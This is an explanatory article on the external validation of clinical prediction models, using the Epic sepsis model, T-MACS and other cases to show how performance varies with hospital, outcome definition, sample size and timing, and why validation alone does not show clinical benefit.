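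Epic's documentation gave a c statistic of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Youssef and colleagues give the range as 0.73 to 0.83. Their lower figure matches an early test in five Colorado hospitals, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019). One of its authors worked for Epic. Patients counted as having sepsis if the hospital had assigned a billing code for it. One result suggested a problem, because the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for lactate, a test doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

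*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) later tested the Epic Sepsis Model independently at the University of Michigan. In 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, the c statistic was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

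Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so the model's apparent loss of 0.13 to 0.20 at a new hospital is not a like-for-like comparison. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and timed its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of US public health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

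Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They kept the hospital (Michigan again), the 77,582 stays and the model the same, and changed only which scores they included, calculating the c statistic from the highest score before a cut-off in each stay.

| Scores counted | c statistic | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were correct |
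|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, and in 85% of the stays with sepsis at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Some fall in performance was inevitable, because early scores rest on less data. But a c statistic of 0.47 is no better than chance, so the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. Jenna Wiens, the senior author, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Similar operational inputs also improved Pike's model in Boston.

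The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance the model lost by changing hospitals. The model might well have scored low at Epic's own three health systems too under the Michigan definitions. The two studies had different estimands, in the terms of Alpers and Westphal.

### Variation between hospitals using the same model

A network of nine US hospitals, all using the first version, provides a better measure of the effect of place. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The c statistics ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays) had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56, and two with under 5% had the highest, though other hospitals fitted the pattern less closely.

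Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and obtained 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). A prediction interval calculated from the eleven values is much wider, from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The pooling counts Michigan twice, for overlapping periods, so the eleven results come from ten hospitals or health systems.

They did the same for Epic's other models. The table compares the pooled c statistics with the company's own figures.

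| What the model predicts | Pooled c statistic | Lowest and highest site | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year or less | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

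The deterioration model lost almost no performance on average, perhaps partly because its outcome, death or an unplanned move to intensive care, is easier to define and time than sepsis. The lowest values for deterioration and readmission came from unusual groups, 500 patients with covid-19 and 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home, respectively, so they reflect a change in clinical context as much as a change of hospital.

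For all five models, Patel and colleagues report an I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, of at least 93%. A high I² doesn't by itself mean that the differences are large. In studies of tens of thousands of patients, chance errors are so small that even a trivial difference between hospitals produces an I² near 100%. The spread of the site results is more useful to a hospital than I².

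### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

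Epic reported c statistics of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. A 2025 study of 35,076 emergency department encounters found 0.90. Three larger or broader evaluations followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham in silent mode, where the model scored live patients but clinicians did not see the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it in silent mode, at Tufts Medicine. All three used versions of Sepsis-3, an international definition that Epic had also used to train the model.

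| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | Tuned locally | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | Yes | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 54,420 | 3.5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 1.8% | Yes | 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | Yes | 0.89 |
| Tufts Medicine, Boston | 31,951 | 3.3% | No | 0.86 |

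Comparing these results with the 0.63 from the 2021 study exaggerates the improvement. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently on the same patients, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version scored higher in all four systems. The 2026 studies also included many patients who visited the emergency department and went home, and these patients are easy to rank below those with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, they made up 68% of encounters. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the c statistic was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

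The results still depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions and obtained 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the model gave no usable warning for them.

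The new version kept most of its discrimination before doctors acted, unlike the old one. Wong and colleagues found c statistics of 0.80 to 0.90 for scores that came before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. At Mass General Brigham, counting only scores before the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but counting only those before the first lactate order lowered the c statistic to 0.75.

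Most studies reduce each stay to its highest score, which can also overstate the performance of a model that gives a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, for every hour of a stay, whether the recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The c statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The hourly results are closer to what ward nurses and doctors experience, although they depend on the length of the time window.

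The better results may not be due to local tuning, because the untuned model at Tufts did as well as some of the tuned ones and performed at the top of Epic's own range. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the untuned model, because all four of their systems had tuned it. The gain could equally come from the new algorithm, or from Epic and its testers now using the same definition of sepsis. Separating these explanations would require comparing tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

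### Which results reach print

These figures cover only models that researchers tested and reported on. Only 14 of the 47 studies of kidney injury in intensive care included an external validation, and Shi and colleagues judged 44 of the 47 to be at high risk of bias. Cardiovascular risk prediction is an older field and has had more time for validation. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) cites a 2016 review that counted 363 cardiovascular models and 473 external validations.

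Selection probably makes published losses smaller than the true ones. A developer whose model fails at a second hospital may never submit the result, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals which demand an external validation encourage authors to report one favourable setting. Reviews can add to the problem. For example, Patel and colleagues included only studies that reported a c statistic, which they acknowledge could remove unfavourable results. Their tables omit *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the first Epic sepsis model and reported sensitivity and other measures but no c statistic. In 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Texas, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset.

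Selection can also make losses look larger. Independent researchers tend to test models that are already in wide use, and a famous model's failure is easier to publish than its success. This may have helped make the Michigan result so well known, although the nine-hospital network later found similar values. Developers also often choose the patients, outcome definition and time window for their own figures. When an outside study chooses differently, part of the published loss may come from that difference, as it did with sepsis. The company's documentation is open only to its customers, so most readers cannot check Epic's choices.

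## What can an external validation fail to show?

The first Epic sepsis model ranked patients fairly well at some hospitals and hardly better than chance at others. These results all came from external validations, yet anyone who had read only one would have been wrong about some of the other hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that such variation is normal and that nobody should call a prediction model "validated". In their view, a single external validation describes performance in one place, in one period and with one way of measuring patients, and doesn't support claims about anywhere else.

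Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a model's performance varies: patient populations vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. Patients can differ between centres even within a single study. At the nine largest centres in an ovarian tumour study, the average age of the women ranged from 43 to 56, and the Italian cancer centres differed from one another too. Measurement can change the result even when the patients are the same. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, eight radiologists looked at the same scans of 100 patients with liver cancer and judged how likely it was that the tumour had invaded small blood vessels. The c statistic ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the radiologists. A validation that relied on one radiologist would have produced only one of these values.

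They add that good, consistent results from tens of locations would not guarantee that the model works at the next one. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, since no drug trial guarantees the drug's effect in the next hospital either, and they do call such a record reassuring. Their argument is more useful as an objection to the word "validated", which presents a result obtained under certain conditions as a permanent property of the model. They want more validation, and they accept that a precise calibration curve close to the ideal line shows that the predicted risks were accurate in the setting tested.

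### Data chosen because they were available

A readily available dataset may leave out some of the patients a model is meant for. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* gives the example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort restricted to people aged 40 to 69. QRISK3 is intended for ages 25 to 84, so a test on UK Biobank would provide no evidence about patients aged 25 to 39 or 70 to 84. For a model meant for British general practice, the paper recommends databases of general practice records.

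Some journals refuse development studies that lack an external validation. Collins and colleagues call this policy outdated and warn that it encourages developers to add a meaningless validation to get published, using a sample that is too small or unrepresentative, or even part of their own data mislabelled as external.

Convenient data can still be useful for validation. Routine records are inexpensive and may resemble everyday practice more closely than data collected specially for a study. But it is important to check them first, for example by asking whether every input would have been available at the moment of prediction and whether staff measured the outcome as they would in practice. Despite the criticism of convenient datasets, Collins and colleagues still expect most models to need new data, because the development data often don't reflect the patients the model is intended for.

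### Was the test hard or easy?

Because case mix affects the result of a validation, readers need to know how much the new patients differed from the development patients. Debray and colleagues measure this difference with a membership model. This is a logistic regression, fitted to both groups of patients together, that uses the original model's inputs and the outcome to predict which dataset each patient came from. A c statistic of 0.5 means the regression cannot distinguish the two groups, and higher values mean they differ more.

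Debray and colleagues validated their thrombosis model in three groups, with membership c statistics of 0.56, 0.71 and 0.68. Validation in the first group therefore tested little more than reproducibility, while validation in the other two tested transportability. The standard deviation of the model's log-odds scores was 1.45 in the development data, 1.47 in the first group and larger in the other two, where the model ranked patients better.

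The first group also shows a weakness of the method. Its patients looked almost the same as the development patients, but 16% of them had thrombosis, compared with 22% of the development patients, and the model overestimated their risk. The two groups must have differed in something that nobody had recorded or that the model left out. A membership model can't detect such differences directly, so validation in a group that looks almost the same as the development group can still reveal a calibration problem. The method also needs the developers' patient records, or at least summaries of them, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's scores.

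Reweighting can estimate how the model would have performed if the validation patients had had the same characteristics as the development patients. Each validation patient receives the weight

weight = frequency of such patients in the development data / frequency of such patients in the validation data

Suppose 20% of the development patients and 40% of the validation patients are over 80. Reweighting the validation data to match the development data counts each patient over 80 as half a patient and each younger one as 1.33 patients (80%/60%). If the model's performance then returns to its internal level, the loss came from the mix of patients. Reweighting can't replace kinds of patients who are missing from the validation data or correct for a different relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

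Weights usually come from a membership model, which estimates how likely a patient is to belong to the development data rather than the validation data. These estimates can be wrong for individual patients. If the validation patients are older on average, a simple logistic regression gives younger patients a higher probability of belonging to the development data. A 20-year-old will then get a very high probability even if no development patient was under 50.

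Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, replace the membership model with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. They train it only on development data, so it reconstructs familiar kinds of patient well and unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the error therefore measures how unusual a patient is. Developers can share the trained network without sharing patient records, and researchers can reuse it for every new validation.

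One study tested a reweighting method on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. For each hospital, the study built a logistic regression on the other four and tested it on the one left out. Performance was worse than at internal validation in four of the five hospitals. After reweighting, the gap shrank or disappeared in three of these, so most of the loss there came from differences in the mix of patients. The gap remained in Hospital 5, where mortality was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% in the other four.

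The importance of this finding depends on where doctors will use the model. If they will use it only in the original four hospitals, a loss of performance caused by different patients elsewhere matters little. If they will use it in the new hospital, the loss matters even if reweighting accounts for it, because patients there would still receive poor predictions.

Similarity between patient groups can also explain why a model passes one external test and fails another. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at each of the others. For each pair of hospitals, they calculated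 how much the distributions of patients and outcomes differed, and the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk.

Calibration error increased with the difference between hospitals, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients treated with surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Models trained at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where 22% of the surgery-only patients were alive without recurrence after five years, had an average error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the figures were 25% and 24%. In Graz, where the figure was 62%, the error was nearly 0.35. A developer who had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have found low error on two other continents and missed the much larger error in Graz.

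The result is partly inevitable, because a model trained where most patients relapse will overestimate risk where most do not. The same few hospitals also appear in many of the pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Still, the difference in five-year outcomes alone predicted the calibration error about as well as the full comparison did, if not better (correlations of 0.80 and 0.74). A hospital choosing between published models can therefore learn something by comparing its own outcome frequency with that in each model's development data.

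### Too few patients

Chance alone can make a good model look bad, or a bad one look good. For the O:E ratio, the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If each of n patients has the outcome with probability φ, the number of events O has a standard deviation of √(nφ(1 − φ)). Dividing this by the expected number, nφ, gives the relative error, which is also approximately the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. Because nφ is about equal to O,

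standard error of ln(O:E) ≈ √((1 − φ)/O)

The 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96 × standard error) to the estimate multiplied by that same factor. The table shows the result for an outcome that affects 10% of patients.

| Patients | Events | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.77 to 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.88 to 1.14 |
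| 4,000 | 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

With 50 events, even a ratio of 1 is compatible with the model's average predicted risk being 30% too high or 23% too low. The lower mortality at Hospital 5 may also be due to chance. A mortality of 2.7% among its 1,672 patients means about 45 deaths, for which the formula gives an interval of roughly 2.0% to 3.6%. That interval includes the 3.4% mortality of the other hospitals.

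*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that can be used to check the formula. The model predicts whether adults admitted with covid-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or die, and 43% of patients had at least one of these outcomes. Riley, Snell and colleagues calculated that a confidence interval for the O:E ratio no wider than 0.22 requires 423 patients, 182 of them with the outcome. For 182 events, the formula gives a standard error of 0.056 and an interval from 0.90 to 1.12, which matches the target width of 0.22.

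Other measures require different sample sizes. Estimating the c statistic with a confidence interval 0.1 wide required 347 patients, and estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949, with 408 events. The study would therefore need at least 949 patients, and more if their risks were more alike.

These calculations are meant to replace a rule of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large data set. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues accept this as a starting point but object that precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They simulated many validations of the covid-19 model, assuming its predicted risks were exactly right.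 In simulated studies of 100 patients, the observed frequency among those with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. With 100 events, the calibration curves still differed by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range of risk, and with 408 events they differed by 5 to 15.

A small study can still contribute if researchers combine it with others. Researchers who plan to use an existing data set can calculate the expected width of the confidence intervals before they pay for access, and use it to decide whether the study is worth doing.

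### Pass marks

Many researchers judge a validation by whether the c statistic exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 c statistics and confidence limits from PubMed abstracts and compared the distribution of the c statistics with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below. Some researchers may reanalyse their data until the c statistic passes the threshold, for example by trying other random splits, removing patients who lower it or changing the outcome. Others may report only the best of several models. Rejection by journals can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers by their novelty. Values inflated in these ways would also fall when somebody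 else tests the model, which may explain some of the drop in performance at external validation.

No single threshold for the c statistic suits every outcome. A value of 0.6 may be high for an outcome that is hard to predict, while 0.8 may be unremarkable where strong predictors exist. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) state that no value of the c statistic shows that a model is useful.

Another common criterion counts a model as validated if the confidence interval from the new study includes the c statistic originally reported. Small studies meet this criterion more easily because their intervals are wider. Suppose the original c statistic was 0.76. A study with a few dozen events that finds 0.68 (interval 0.58 to 0.78) would validate the model, while a very large study that finds 0.74 (interval 0.73 to 0.75) would not, although its estimate is higher and far more reliable. A c statistic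 close to 0.5 is still good evidence against a model.

### What an average hides

An O:E ratio or a c statistic summarises performance across the whole validation sample, so it can hide much worse performance in some groups. The 2024 guidance on external validation illustrates this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial and tested on 38,642 others. The O:E ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1, but the model overestimated mortality among patients with a predicted risk above 20%, by up to 30 percentage points at the highest risks. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups by risk, as many studies do, would have hidden most of this error because nine of the ten groups had average predictions below 20%.

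In the Dutch heart-valve study, predictions were less accurate for patients unlike the development patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues classed a patient as dissimilar if the autoencoder's error was larger than for 90% of the development patients. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. In all five hospitals, the score was markedly worse for dissimilar patients than for the others, a difference that was not visible in the overall score. When they divided Hospital 4's patients into tenths by dissimilarity, the prediction error grew gradually and then jumped in the last tenth.

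The unusual patients may have had a higher Brier score simply because they were sicker, although the c statistic also differed between the two groups. The Brier score rises with the frequency of the outcome even if every predicted risk is correct. The best possible score is 0.03 for a group in which everyone has a 3% risk, and 0.09 if everyone has a 10% risk. The samples were also small, since each tenth of Hospital 4 contained about 200 patients and, on average, eight deaths.

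Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose different remedies depending on how common the dissimilar patients are. In Hospitals 2 and 3, where there were few, doctors could use the model with an automatic check that withholds predictions for unusual patients. In the other three hospitals, where they made up a substantial share, developers should adapt the model first. Researchers should also check groups defined in advance, such as ethnic groups, since the model can perform poorly for a group whose members don't have unusual records. But dividing patients into more groups leaves fewer events in each, so a validation large enough for the overall result may be far too small for its subgroups.

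### Accurate models that do not help

An external validation can be large, representative and favourable without showing that using the model would improve any decision. For example, a doctor might see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a condition, and act when the predicted risk reaches 10%. If two versions of a model rank these patients identically, but one gives correct risks and the other inflated risks, the doctor acts on more patients when using the second.

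| | Correct risks | Inflated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients above 10% | 300 | 700 |
| True positives | 80 | 98 |
| False positives | 220 | 602 |
| Net benefit | 80/1,000 − 220/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.056 | 98/1,000 − 602/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.031 |

Both versions have the same c statistic. The version with inflated risks finds 18 more patients with the condition but leads doctors to treat 382 more people needlessly, or about 21 for each extra case found. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% accepts at most nine needless treatments per extra case. The inflated risks cut the model's net benefit by nearly half, although it is still higher than that of treating everybody or nobody, which is 0 in both cases here.

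A model can lose all of its net benefit in a new population. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) describes cardiovascular models that researchers moved to populations with a different frequency of disease. The models ran a substantial risk of having a lower net benefit than no model, and adjusting them to the new frequency reduced that risk. Collins and colleagues also note that the Framingham score had no net benefit in Britain at the treatment thresholds of the time.

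A model can be well calibrated at a new hospital and still be of little use for deciding treatment. The models that Bertsimas and colleagues trained in Graz were well calibrated in Cleveland, because both hospitals had relatively low-risk patients. But they predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly every Cleveland patient, so they hardly separated the patients who needed chemotherapy from those who did not. Using them had about the same net benefit as treating every patient.

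Conversely, a miscalibrated model can be useful. The heart attack model that overestimated high risks was accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors are likely to set their threshold, and it had a higher net benefit than treating everyone. Net benefit depends on the threshold, though, and clinicians can differ widely on where to set it. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries what risk of malignancy would lead them to choose extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Validation studies therefore need to report net benefit over the full range of thresholds that doctors and patients find reasonable.

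### What impact studies add

Net benefit is calculated on the assumption that doctors act on every prediction above the threshold and that the action has the expected effect. In practice, doctors may ignore the model, already know what it predicts, or lack an effective treatment for the patients it identifies. An impact study tests these assumptions by comparing care with and without the model. The best design is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of clinicians, such as wards or practices, to receive the model's predictions or not. Randomising groups prevents doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group.

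*Impact of a Clinical Decision Model for Febrile Children* reports a randomised trial in an emergency department. The model estimated the risk of pneumonia and other serious bacterial infections, and had shown good discrimination at external validation. The researchers considered the results consistent with earlier studies of such models, which had found effects on the process of care but few on patients' outcomes, costs or efficiency. The external validation had shown that the model could recognise sick children, but not that using it would improve their outcomes.

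Other models have improved clinical outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review of 44 studies, found improvements in 22, no improvement in 10, and no evaluation of outcomes in the other 12. The share of successes is probably inflated, because hospitals have less reason to publish disappointing results. Models can also cause harm if, as *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* warns, doctors withhold a beneficial treatment from patients whom a model puts at low risk.

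An effective model can look worse at its next validation. Suppose it correctly identifies patients with a 20% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 10% of these patients will then have the complication, so a later validation will have an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.5. Without a comparison group, the analyst can't tell whether treatment prevented complications or the model overestimated risk.

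Trials are too expensive to run for every model, and *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* notes that researchers have formally studied the effect on health outcomes for only a very small proportion of them. External validation with a net benefit analysis can at least eliminate models that have no prospect of helping. For models that guide treatment, *From algorithms to action* describes a cheaper step between external validation and a new trial. It uses data from a trial that has already randomised patients to a treatment or a control. The analyst averages the outcomes of patients whose random assignment matched the model's recommendation, then does the same for current practice. Comparing the two averages shows which policy would have led to better outcomes if doctors followed it.

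## When is testing at one hospital enough?

A hospital may build a prediction model only for its own patients. Testing the model in another city would measure its performance on people the hospital will never treat. Futoma and colleagues argue that such a model doesn't have to work anywhere else, and they illustrate this with two hypothetical hospitals.

Hospital A, a large specialist centre, builds a model that identifies patients at high risk of a diarrhoeal infection that spreads in hospitals. A study of later patients shows that the model helps staff to prevent outbreaks, so the hospital adopts it. Its rural partner, hospital B, installs the same model, but it performs poorly there because hospital B lacks hospital A's antibiotic stewardship policy, a set of rules against unnecessary antibiotics. The developers had unintentionally trained the model for a hospital with such a policy.

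Futoma and colleagues don't explain how the policy affects the predictions, but one explanation is plausible. Antibiotics can set off this kind of infection by killing harmless gut bacteria. Where rules restrict a strong antibiotic, only a few very ill patients receive it. The weight that the model learned from such patients at hospital A would be too large for the many fairly healthy patients who receive the drug where doctors prescribe it freely.

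The failure at hospital B is no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. Hospital A has already tested it on its own later patients, and its next patients will be treated under the same antibiotic policy. Futoma and colleagues call the demand for success elsewhere a proxy for validity. A model that worked everywhere would also work at hospital A, so people treat success in other places as evidence about hospital A. But hospital A doesn't need the proxy because it can measure the model's performance on its own patients.

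They also see a trade-off between breadth and local performance. Information about local practice, such as which tests doctors order and when, is often highly predictive but differs between hospitals. A developer who wants one model for every hospital has to give up some of this information, and the model may end up mediocre at many hospitals instead of strong at one. Software companies still prefer a single model because it spreads their costs over many customers, and many journals ask for results from outside hospitals.

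Their evidence for the trade-off is thin. They cite three works on early warning scores for deteriorating patients, which are about how well widely used scores perform, not whether a local model would have done better. They also exempt research into the causes of disease. A study of which covid-19 patients develop a cytokine storm, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, should not depend on one hospital's measuring equipment.

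### When internal validation suffices

*Targeted validation* reaches a similar conclusion from the intended use of a model. If the development data are already the closest match to the intended patients, testing the model elsewhere adds little. Sperrin and colleagues say that the lack of an external validation is then not a concern, provided that the developers meet these conditions:

- The development data represent the target population and setting.
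- The sample is large enough for the number of inputs.
- The developers limit overfitting and correct the remaining optimism, for example by bootstrapping.
- The correction repeats every modelling step.
- The developers check performance in different periods and in subgroups of patients.

Some projects within a single hospital do not meet the condition about representative data. For example, a model built on a hospital's intensive care records and then used on its general wards is applied to a different patient population.

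T-MACS, the chest pain model, shows how the evidence needed grows with the intended use. Its equation, as *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* gives it, adds up six yes-or-no signs and the level of troponin T on arrival:

log-odds = −4.766 + 0.089 × troponin + 1.713 × (ischaemia on the electrocardiogram) + 0.847 × (worsening angina) + 0.607 × (pain spreading to the right arm) + 1.417 × (pain with vomiting) + 2.058 × (sweating) + 1.208 × (low blood pressure)

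Patients can go home if their risk is below 2% (log-odds of −3.89). A patient with none of the six signs is below this limit if the troponin is under about 10 nanograms per litre. Any sign except right-arm pain puts almost every patient above it. The decision to discharge therefore often depends on a few units of one blood test. For a patient without any signs, a reading of 8 gives a risk of 1.7% and a reading of 12 gives 2.4%, so a hospital whose test reads four units higher would keep some patients whom another hospital would send home.

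If only the Manchester hospital that supplied the development data used T-MACS, a careful internal validation would answer most of its questions about the model, because its records already reflect its laboratory, its patients and its way of taking a history. But doctors across Greater Manchester now rely on the model, and their hospitals have other laboratories and patients, so it needs to be tested there too. Using it in London or across the whole United Kingdom would likewise require results from hospitals in those areas.

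Tests at distant hospitals can mislead in either direction. In the British studies, T-MACS consistently classed more than 40% of patients as very low risk. Among 1,244 patients in Australia and New Zealand, it classed only 20% as very low risk and missed one of 114 heart attacks. The rule was very safe there, but it would have avoided only about half as many admissions. A British hospital that planned its beds from the Australasian figure would have greatly underestimated how many admissions the rule could avoid. The difference may come partly from the data. According to the protocol, the British studies did not have to rely on surrogate variables, which implies that some of the others did.

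### Why the hospital still needs a test on later patients

Futoma and colleagues say that any model doctors will use must at least perform well on future patients at its own hospital. Bootstrapping and ordinary cross-validation can't show this because they mix patients from all years. If practice changed halfway through the data, patients from before and after the change appear in both the training and test groups.

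The change can be as small as a new laboratory analyser. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a laboratory that switches to another manufacturer's analyser. The normal range for the thyroid hormone FT4 is 7 to 16 picomoles per litre on the old analyser and 11 to 21 on the new one. A reading of 18 is therefore high on the old analyser and normal on the new one, but the patients' records don't mention the switch. A model trained on data from both periods learns a compromise, whereas all future patients will have readings from the new analyser. Testing the model on only the most recent patients would show how much this matters.

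A test on live patients also checks how data reach the model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied a real counterpart of the model at hospital A, a University of Michigan model that estimates every inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The researchers trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and ran it in silent mode on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The c statistic was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on archived data from the year before, and the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

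The covid-19 pandemic began towards the end of the earlier year and continued through the live one, so changes in patients and care were an obvious possible explanation for the performance gap. To separate the causes, the researchers extracted the live year's data again, this time from the research archive, and compared the model's performance on the two versions. Most of the gap came from how the data were supplied, and little from changes in patients or care.

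The archive receives its data between a day and a week late, after further processing, while the live system had to use whatever had arrived within about eight hours. Staff may also enter a blood pressure in the afternoon and date it to the morning, so the archive makes it look available from the morning even though the live model could not have used it until the afternoon. The loss in discrimination was small and the confidence intervals overlap widely, but neither resampling nor external validation on another hospital's archive would have revealed its cause.

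Performance can also remain stable for years at the hospital where a model was built. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a system that recognises self-harm in the short notes emergency nurses write when patients arrive. They built it on notes from a large Melbourne hospital from 2012 to 2017. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a system finds more cases with fewer false alarms, was 0.84 on held-back notes from those years and 0.84 on 329,655 notes from the next four years. It was 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 kilometres away, where notes were twice as long and more of the self-harm involved swallowing medicines. The Melbourne hospital can keep using the system, just as hospital A can.

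### Local models against imported ones

Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, tested Futoma's trade-off more directly. They predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted, using 288,962 visits to two children's hospitals, in Boston and Los Angeles, and a general hospital near Boston. For each hospital they compared models trained on its own data, trained on data from all three hospitals, imported unchanged from another hospital, and imported then refitted to local data. The table shows the c statistics, with one value for each hospital a model came from.

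| Tested at | Local | Pooled | Imported unchanged | Imported and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's Hospital | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| Children's Hospital Los Angeles | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| South Shore Hospital | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.91 |

Imported models did much worse than local ones, which supports Futoma and colleagues. But the pooled model matched the local model at every site, so training on several hospitals' data did not reduce performance. The imported models failed because they were trained without local data. The refitted models improved because they were retrained on local patients, using inputs chosen elsewhere. Barak-Corren and colleagues call these models "calibrated", but rescaling risks can't raise a c statistic from 0.62 to 0.87.

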